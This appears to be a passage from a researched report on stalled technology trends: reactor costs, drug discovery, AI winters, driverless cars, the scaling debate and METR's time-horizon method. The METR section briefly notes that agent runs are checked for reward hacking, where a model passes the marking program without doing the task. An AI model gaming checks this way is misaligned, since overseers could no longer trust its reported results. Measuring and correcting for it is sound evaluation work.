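| N4 | 1,500 MW | 4 | 126 months |

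Grubler mainly blamed changes in design. EDF moved to larger reactors because it expected them to be cheaper per kilowatt, but more complex building sites and longer construction times cancelled out the savings. French industry then replaced parts of the design it had licensed from the US company Westinghouse, and finally developed its own N4 reactor. EDF also slowed construction in the 1980s, when it had too much capacity, to keep its skilled workforce busy. Grubler thought better safety features had added little to the cost. Operating costs stayed flat from 1984, even though EDF increasingly had to adjust the reactors' output to follow demand.

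EDF hadn't published the cost of individual reactors, so Grubler estimated them from yearly investment totals and assumptions about how spending was spread over each construction period. In 2012 the French national audit office released its own figures. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used these figures and found that costs rose 3.8% a year, compared with 9.0% in Grubler's estimates. The most expensive pair of reactors in their data cost about twice as much per megawatt as the cheapest. The two sets of figures are mostly similar for the early reactors but differ for the later ones.

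Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell as EDF repeated the same type of reactor, although overall experience did not lower them. This supports the case for standardisation, but the evidence is fairly weak. Reactor size, construction time and total experience rose together, and an ordinary regression showed no significant effect for any of them. The result came from a second method, which combines closely related variables before estimating their effects.

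Costs rose much more in the United States. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, studied 107 US plants and estimated that each doubling of total capacity multiplied the cost per kilowatt by about 2.15. Industry guidelines for new designs assume that the cost falls by about 6% per doubling. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed. The first plant built was the cheapest in three of these designs and among the cheapest in the fourth.

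Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase in the cost of one type of nuclear plant from 1976 to 1987. The reactor hardware stayed much the same, but managing its construction became far more expensive. Engineers had to rework designs as safety rules changed, and craft workers in one set of interviews were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor planning and missing tools or materials.

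Eash-Gates and colleagues also modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction, another 30% to research and design changes, and the rest to other declines in productivity. A new design let air cool the reactor in an emergency without an operator's help, but it needed a steel shell five times as thick. Safety also influenced the second and third groups, so its total share could be more than 30%. The containment building accounts for only 3–4% of a plant's cost, but other large structures on the site probably had similar problems.

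*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) argued that researchers had drawn a misleading picture from France and the United States. It covered 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, and concluded that nuclear power has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Costs rose more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell steadily. A summary of the same title by the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, notes that South Korea began by importing large, proven reactors and that a single utility designs, builds and runs them all.

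In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility without an independent audit. They also criticised the use of overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. At a 7% rate with even spending, interest adds about 19% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 43% if it takes ten. Overnight cost therefore misses part of the increase in cost when construction takes longer.

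Koomey and colleagues also argued that the French audit figures left out interest and €10 billion in engineering and other costs. Including these would make the reactors more expensive, but it would make the increase steeper only if the missing costs fell mostly on later reactors. Both sides accept that cost trends differ from country to country. They disagree mainly about how much can be concluded from South Korea. Its figures are unaudited and cover only one country, so they are enough to question a universal law of rising costs but don't justify predicting that costs will fall.

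Using public data, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that construction costs for Chinese nuclear plants had halved by the early 2000s and stayed roughly stable afterwards. By their figures, costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s, and at least doubled in France. Chinese reactors usually take five to six years to build, about half as long as French or US ones.

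Liu and colleagues mainly credit an effort to replace imported parts with Chinese ones, some of which cost half as much. Stable regulation, cheap state loans and guaranteed electricity prices also helped. But replacing imports can lower costs only once. China's nuclear capacity grew from less than 10 gigawatts in the mid-2000s to about 62 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. Capacity doubled more than twice while costs stayed roughly flat. China has avoided the cost increases seen elsewhere, but its reactors haven't followed a learning curve like that of solar panels.

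Factories make solar panels by the million, while workers build each large reactor on site over several years. A solar manufacturer can try a small change and see the result within weeks. Reactor builders get far fewer chances to learn, and even plants with the same reactor model can differ in their other buildings and equipment.

### Drug discovery

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars that companies spent on research and development had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over sixty years, that rate reduces approvals per dollar by a factor of about 100.

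The number of new drugs approved each year stayed at roughly 20 to 30 until around 2010, according to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a later chapter for the OECD. Since output per dollar fell by about 7% a year, companies must have increased research spending by about 8% a year to keep approvals level.

Chip makers also needed more and more researchers, yet transistor density kept growing exponentially. Falling research productivity alone therefore doesn't explain why the chip and drug industries had such different results. Each generation of chips multiplied the density of the last one, whereas drug companies added treatments one at a time.

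Individual steps in drug research became much cheaper over the same period. Companies could sequence DNA, model proteins and test large numbers of chemicals at a fraction of the earlier cost. Scannell and colleagues proposed four reasons why this hadn't made new drugs cheaper:

- New drugs have to compete with all the successful old ones. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem: it would be hard to sell new pop songs if each had to be better than the Beatles, and the Beatles' records were free and never wore out.
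- Regulators become more cautious after each safety scandal and rarely relax the rules afterwards. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work.
- Companies tended to respond to competition by adding people and money to their research.
- The industry overestimated how well basic biology and mass screening of chemicals would identify drugs that work in patients.

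In the later chapter, Scannell emphasizes competition from old drugs most. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to about a tenth, but it works as well as before. These generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. They leave little profit in diseases that existing drugs treat well, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

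Those diseases also lack good laboratory tests. Animals with bacterial infections were a good guide to which antibiotics would work in people, but no animal test predicts success nearly as well for Alzheimer's. Scannell and Bosley (2016) calculated that a small increase of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and results in patients can be worth as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many chemicals. Cheaper screening therefore helps little if the test is poor. Scannell likewise expected AI to have only a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term, because AI had made most progress in chemistry, which was rarely the bottleneck.

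The decline in drug approvals per research dollar stopped around 2010. Annual approvals then roughly doubled, and after dropping to 37 in 2022, they recovered to 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. Under Eroom's law, approvals per dollar would have halved again between 2010 and 2019, but they rose slightly. Ringel and colleagues (2020) linked the improvement partly to genetic research, which helped companies match drugs to the patients most likely to benefit. Many of the newer drugs treat rare diseases, so the number of eligible patients per drug fell. The recovery would look smaller if measured in patients instead of approvals, and it has made up for only a small part of the hundredfold decline.

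### Which causes could forecasters have foreseen?

Aircraft and processor clocks improved quickly for decades before they stalled. Reactor costs and drug research had shown poor trends for much of their history, so extrapolating those trends would have given better forecasts than assuming that experience would lower costs. The table sorts the main causes across the four cases.

| Cause | Where it mattered | Could forecasters have foreseen it? |
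|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Clock speed, aircraft speed | Yes, but not the exact date |
| Missing demand | Supersonic travel, nuclear power | Partly |
| Regulation | Supersonic travel, US reactors, drugs | The direction, but not the accidents that prompted new rules |
| Harder remaining problems | Drugs | Yes, by about 1980 |
| Loss of standardisation | French reactors | Yes, once EDF chose to change designs |

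Engineers knew about the physical limit on clock speed long before it took effect. Dennard noted in his 1974 paper that leakage below the threshold voltage would not shrink with the transistor. In 2001 Intel's Patrick Gelsinger warned that chips would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor if power kept rising at the same rate. Yet the industry's shared roadmap that year projected clock speeds above 11 gigahertz for 2010. Engineers had solved many earlier problems in time, which gave them some reason to expect another solution.

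Demand was harder to predict. Britain and France overestimated how many passengers would pay for faster flights when they agreed to build Concorde in 1962, though their expectation was reasonable because passengers had just moved from propeller planes to jets. A French government commission made a similar mistake in 1973, when it forecast that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000. Grubler reports that it used only 430. In the United States, utilities made 40% of their nuclear cancellations before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to Koomey and colleagues, so the accident can't be the only reason construction dwindled.

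Regulators sometimes gave years of warning. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test how residents would react to the noise, and about a quarter said they could never learn to live with it. The ban came nine years later. Nobody could have predicted the date of the Three Mile Island accident or the thalidomide disaster, although a forecaster could have expected a serious accident to lead to stricter rules.

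Steward and Wibberley asked in *Nature* in 1980 what was slowing down drug innovation, three decades before the slowdown had a name. Extending the trend from 1950 to 1980 would have predicted the next thirty years fairly well, but the industry kept expecting new laboratory methods to reverse the trend.

EDF's forecasters anticipated the rise in reactor costs. In 1976 they projected that a kilowatt of capacity would cost less than 6,500 francs in 1985, but two years later they raised this to about 7,800, almost exactly what Grubler later estimated. By the 1990s the official projections no longer reflected actual costs, even though insiders must have known about the N4 overruns. Grubler suspects that the projections had by then become a way to present the programme as an economic success.

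## Has progress in AI stalled before?

Parts of AI have stalled several times since the 1960s, in one case for about 25 years and in another for a few months at most. Researchers call the worst of these periods "AI winters", meaning collapses in funding and interest. But funding is a poor measure of ability, and some systems kept improving during a winter.

### The funding cuts of the 1970s

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be able to do every job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". He and his colleagues wrote programs that followed rules of logic and searched possible sequences of steps for one that reached a goal. The programs proved theorems and solved puzzles but did badly on larger problems. The first big funding cut came in 1966, when a panel sponsored by US government agencies harshly criticised machine translation and American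 support for it dried up, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in the Communications of the ACM column *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*.

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he wrote that no part of the field had produced the major impact researchers had promised. Handwriting recognition seemed "completely out of reach", and the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Some scientists were still telling him that all-purpose machine intelligence would be possible in the 1980s.

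Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a program has ten options at each step, it has to examine 10^d sequences to look d steps ahead. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further. If computing power doubles every two years, looking one step further takes almost seven years of hardware improvement, so on problems like these, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in how far ahead the program can look.

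British funders and academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, but it isn't clear how much of this was based on the technology itself. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help deciding on grant requests. Haigh goes further and says it wanted a justification for cutting off funding to one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), from funding work without a direct military purpose because it was concerned about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War.

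Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter. The main professional group for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The cuts hurt a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote much of the field's history. Computer chess, one of the few areas where ability was measured over time, also improved throughout. The best programs played at ordinary club level in the late 1960s and beat their first grandmaster in a tournament in 1988.

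### Expert systems

Lighthill had noticed that some programs worked well when programmers gave them a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. In the 1980s, companies built many such programs, called expert systems. An engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote the specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, ran the rules on test cases and corrected the mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the work on DENDRAL, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional.

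The best-known success was XCON, which worked out how to assemble computers to a customer's order. It began with 480 rules, and its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year (Haigh, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Communications of the ACM). By 1985, businesses were investing about $1 billion a year in AI (Senator, 2026, *Implications for AI Research*).

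Expert systems couldn't learn, so people had to update the rules whenever the products or the facts changed. They also gave unreliable answers to questions near the limits of what their rules covered. By 1989, DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. Senator adds that many of these systems automated only a small part of a job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time, so automating it saved little. Firms that sold special computers for AI lost their market when ordinary workstations became far cheaper.

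Government projects disappointed too. In 1983 DARPA started a programme whose goals included a self-driving military vehicle. The following year the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the vehicles failed, the start-ups collapsed and nobody could get money for AI. DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of 1987, and much of the rest of his scenario came true. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms*, also in Communications of the ACM.

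### Speech recognition in the 2000s

The speech research that Lighthill dismissed made good progress during the second winter, using a different method. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM stopped writing grammar rules and instead used millions of words of text to calculate which words were likely to follow others. By 1984, its system could transcribe sentences from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. Haigh writes that by the end of the 1990s, ordinary home computers could transcribe continuous speech well enough to be useful.

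Researchers measure speech recognition systems by their word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate on recorded telephone conversations fell steeply in the 1990s and then barely moved for most of the 2000s. Rick Rashid, then head of Microsoft's research division, said in 2012 that systems had been getting one word in four or five wrong until neural networks reduced this to one in seven or eight.

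Today's language models are neural networks, programs that learn their parameters from examples. In 2011, Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft trained a neural network on 309 hours of telephone speech. On a standard test, its error rate was 16.1%, compared with 23.6% for the older method trained on the same recordings. Giving the older method about six times as much speech, roughly 2,000 hours, removed only about a quarter of its errors, lowering its rate to 17.1%. By 2016, Microsoft had cut the error rate on the same test to 5.9%, about the same as that of professional transcribers. Errors had halved roughly every three and a half years since 2011.

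Neural networks were already decades old in 2011. Frank Rosenblatt had built one in the late 1950s, and researchers published the standard way to train larger ones in 1986. By 1996, Bell Laboratories' networks were reading handwritten digits on bank cheques, 24 years after Lighthill thought handwriting was out of reach. But training networks that could handle conversation took much more data and computing power than researchers had in the 1980s.

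### Driverless cars

DARPA tried again in 2004 with a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The best entrant covered just over 7 miles of the roughly 140-mile course. Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a similar race. By 2015 Google's test cars had driven a million miles on public roads, and companies began to promise dates for the arrival of driverless cars.

| Company | Promise | What happened |
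|---|---|---|
| Ford | In 2016: cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021 | Its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| Lyft | In 2016: most of its rides in driverless cars by 2021 | Sold its driverless unit in 2021 |
| General Motors | In 2017: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Charged for its first driverless rides in 2022 and gave up in 2024 |
| Waymo (Google's sister company) | In 2018: enough new cars within a few years for a million trips a day | Over half a million trips a week in late 2026 |
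| Tesla | In 2019: more than a million driverless taxis in 2020 | First paid rides in 2025, with a company employee in each car |

Routine driving turned out to be the easy part to automate. Most of the remaining danger comes from situations that are each very rare, though a large fleet encounters some of them all the time. To collect ten examples of something that occurs once in a million miles, a company has to drive about ten million miles.

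In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Uber had sold its driverless unit in 2020, and Apple cancelled its car project in 2024.

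Proving that a car is safe also takes a long time. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo (2026) reported a total of 270 million miles on 24 September 2026, although that includes many versions of its software.

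Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in a suburb of Phoenix in 2020. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh, in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The number doubled about every seven months over that period. In November 2026 the company still put it at "over half a million", according to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026), which estimates that it was between 550,000 and 700,000. By then Waymo operated in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

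California's regulator publishes more detailed figures, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Rides grew 50% from a year earlier, much more slowly than the national figures show up to March. Almost half the miles carried no passenger, and staff helped the cars remotely about four times per 100 rides. Counting trivial collisions, the cars had 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record.

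Rare situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day one tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides with passengers nationwide, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Waymo's fleet was driving about 6 million miles a week that month, roughly one in every 10,000 miles that Americans drive. The promises of 2016 to 2019 about when driverless taxis would be common were at least five years too early, but a paid service now exists and has grown about tenfold in two and a half years.

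### The "scaling wall" of 2024 and 2025

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text, an approach called scaling. In November 2024, news organisations reported that this was giving smaller gains than before. They said that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was not much better at writing code than GPT-4, and that Google was seeing only incremental improvements. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to popularise scaling, told Reuters that the gains had levelled off. Executives at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told the columnist Parmy Olson that there was no plateau, but she concluded in the Taipei Times that AI was on an S-curve and that businesses and regulators could use the pause to catch up.

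OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The table compares OpenAI's own test results for GPT-4.5, the earlier GPT-4o, and o3-mini, a small, cheap model trained to reason.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 31% | 38% | 61% |
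| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38% | 63% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so scaling hadn't stopped working. But it cost 15 to 30 times as much per token as GPT-4o, and o3-mini outperformed it on everything except factual recall. Within two months of releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API.

Reasoning models such as o3-mini get an extra stage of training called reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks. The model writes many long attempts at each problem, a program marks them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of steps that led to correct answers. The model learns to try different approaches and check its own work. It also becomes more accurate when it has more time to work on a problem.

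In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the clearest evidence that a new training stage could improve a language model without making it larger. DeepSeek applied only reinforcement learning to an existing model, and the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and also had a mixed reception. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared it to an expert with a doctorate, but many users saw only a modest improvement and were angry that OpenAI had removed older models. The company restored GPT-4o within days. Senator wrote that the release had made people more sceptical that scaling alone would lead to human-level AI. However, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so the disappointment was weak evidence about the value of larger training runs. Both the ECI and METR's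 time horizon kept rising after GPT-5.

It's still unclear how far the returns from scaling had fallen, because the companies never published the results of the disappointing runs. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind said the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as any his team had seen, and partly credited better training on text and other data before the reinforcement-learning stage. Google had an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the GPT-4.5 results better than the idea that scaling had stopped producing gains.

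### How long did it take for a new method to take over?

In four of the five cases, one method flattened and another took over.

| What flattened | Roughly when | What took over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose search and logic | Early 1970s | Expert systems, early 1980s | About 10 years |
| Expert systems | 1987 | Neural networks, about 2012 | About 25 years |
| Statistical speech recognition | About 2000 | Neural networks, 2011 | About 10 years |
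| Driverless cars | 2018–2021, when promised dates passed | No single new method | About 5 years |
| Larger training runs | 2024 | Training models to reason | A few months at most |

Driverless cars don't fit the pattern well. Much of their progress came from years of collecting data and fixing one problem after another, although neural networks also took over more of the driving software.

In the other four cases, the successor already existed when progress with the older method levelled off. DENDRAL was running when Lighthill wrote his report, and the training method for neural networks was a year old when the expert-systems market collapsed. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, two months before the reports that progress had stalled. Even a forecaster who knew about these methods would have struggled to predict when they would take over, because some were ready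 for use and others weren't practical until decades later, when there was enough data and computing power.

Predicting that neural networks would replace expert systems would have been hard too. In the 1990s, AI researchers were also excited about genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating evolution, and about networks of probabilities designed by human experts.

If an ability has been doubling every year and then stops improving for six months, a forecast that extends the old trend will be too high by a factor of 1.4. After a ten-year pause like the one in speech recognition, the forecast would be too high by a factor of about 1,000.

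## Are the abilities of AI systems growing exponentially?

The answer depends on the unit, because the same progress can produce curves of different shapes. Scores on a single benchmark follow an S-curve because they can't pass 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, doubling every few months.

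### One rate of progress in three units

Researchers often analyse test results with item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of success, p, depends only on the gap between them:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

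Suppose an AI developer's systems gain one point of ability every year. Suppose also that one-hour tasks have a difficulty of zero, and that making a task four times as long adds one point of difficulty.

| Year | Ability | Score on one-hour tasks | Gain in score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | – | 56 seconds |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 points | 4 minutes |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 points | 15 minutes |
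| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 points | 1 hour |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 points | 4 hours |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points | 16 hours |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 points | 64 hours |

Ability rises in a straight line, the score follows an S-curve and the horizon grows exponentially. From year 3 onwards, the score rises by 23, 15 and then 7 points, so someone who saw only those scores might conclude that progress was slowing down, while someone who saw only the horizons might say that the systems had become 4,096 times as capable in six years.

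Published papers have made both mistakes. One 2025 paper inferred diminishing returns from shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 44% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, so no later model could gain more than 14 points. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which lowers the real ceiling further. Going from 86% to 90% also removes more than a quarter of the wrong answers. Returns may have been diminishing, but small gains on a nearly saturated test are poor evidence of it.

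A 2026 paper made the opposite mistake when it took the doubling of the time horizon to mean that AI would be "5000 times" more capable by 2030. A 5,000-fold increase takes just over 12 doublings, or about four years at one doubling every four months. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach tasks that take a person 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. An agent that could complete half of such tasks would be extraordinary, but the 5,000-fold increase is in the length of the tasks. In the invented example, a similar increase in the horizon corresponds to a gain of six points in ability.

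The ECI works like the ability column. Epoch AI estimates that it rose by 14 points a year from the end of 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and versions of the index, so the gap between them is only weak evidence that progress has sped up. METR found a larger change at Anthropic, whose models have gained ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That estimate includes models Anthropic hasn't released.

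The ECI can rise steadily while the time horizon rises exponentially. If the index gains 14 points a year and the horizon doubles every four months, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. Forecasters use such conversions to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. The conversion only works if a doubling corresponds to the same number of points for longer tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

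METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Each has written instructions, a place to submit the solution and a program that marks it. A short task might be to look up a fact, and a longer one to train a program that sorts data into categories.

METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR couldn't get reliable times for 29% of the tasks and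 uses an expert's figure for those instead.

Next, AI agents attempt each task six times. METR checks the runs for reward hacking, which means passing the marking program without doing the task, and corrects the scores where necessary. It also checks that the agent had a large enough token budget.

METR then fits a curve that relates each agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

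Here t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the agent's ability, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR does not use the release dates to estimate the horizons. The method therefore does not force the points onto an exponential curve.

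The human times come from people who are new to the code or project. An employee who knows it well could often do the same task much faster, so a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by that employee. METR also excludes tasks that people could easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

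### What METR found

The table shows some of the estimates that METR published with Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
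| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 in a year. Researchers disagree about whether the differences reflect a lasting acceleration. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its measurements, so the figures in the table are slightly out of date.

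The trend also changed when METR revised its tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the original suite of 170 tasks and 131 days on the new suite. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing them.

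The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. The new suite has 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

METR can measure a model's horizon accurately only if the suite includes enough tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

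In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to claims that Mythos had "broken" the chart. He argued that the suite might be too easy to measure a 50% horizon but still left plenty of room for improvement at success rates of 80% or 95%. This is a good reason to keep using the suite at those rates, but it doesn't help determine the model's 50% horizon.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

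Models did worse on the new tasks that required judgment. In one, they had to design a new test of AI abilities. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

Even so, models improved at test design. METR rated the best work from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Two ratings on a verbal scale can't show whether the improvement was exponential. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without a clear right answer to remain hard to establish.

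One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning depends on answers that a program can check quickly. It may take months to find out whether a research idea is good, so developers can't train a model on millions of attempts to come up with one. METR's main suite consists of tasks that a program can score, so it measures progress in the kind of work that best suits this training method.

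### Errors in the human times

METR treats the time each task takes humans as exactly known, although it often comes from a few people or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, tested how much this matters by allowing for uncertainty in the human times and recalculating the horizons and their trend. ErnestScribbler left practically all of the coding to AI.

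The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. Uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's usual method leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

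The doubling time is more robust because errors that affect every task equally don't change it. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long. The line on the logarithmic chart would move up but keep the same slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of METR's chart. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger professionals for harder tasks. If the professionals who did the hard tasks were twice as fast as those who did the easy ones, the longest horizons should be about twice as long. The rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 would then be 7.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would be 13% shorter than METR's chart shows.

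METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve shared by all the models, and their version predicted results better on data they had held back. The curve was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and close to a straight line elsewhere.

The best models passed through most of this flat region in 2024. The horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May to about 40 minutes for o1 in December. That eightfold increase probably required less improvement in ability than an eightfold increase from one hour to eight hours would. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may therefore come from the mix of tasks, although Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

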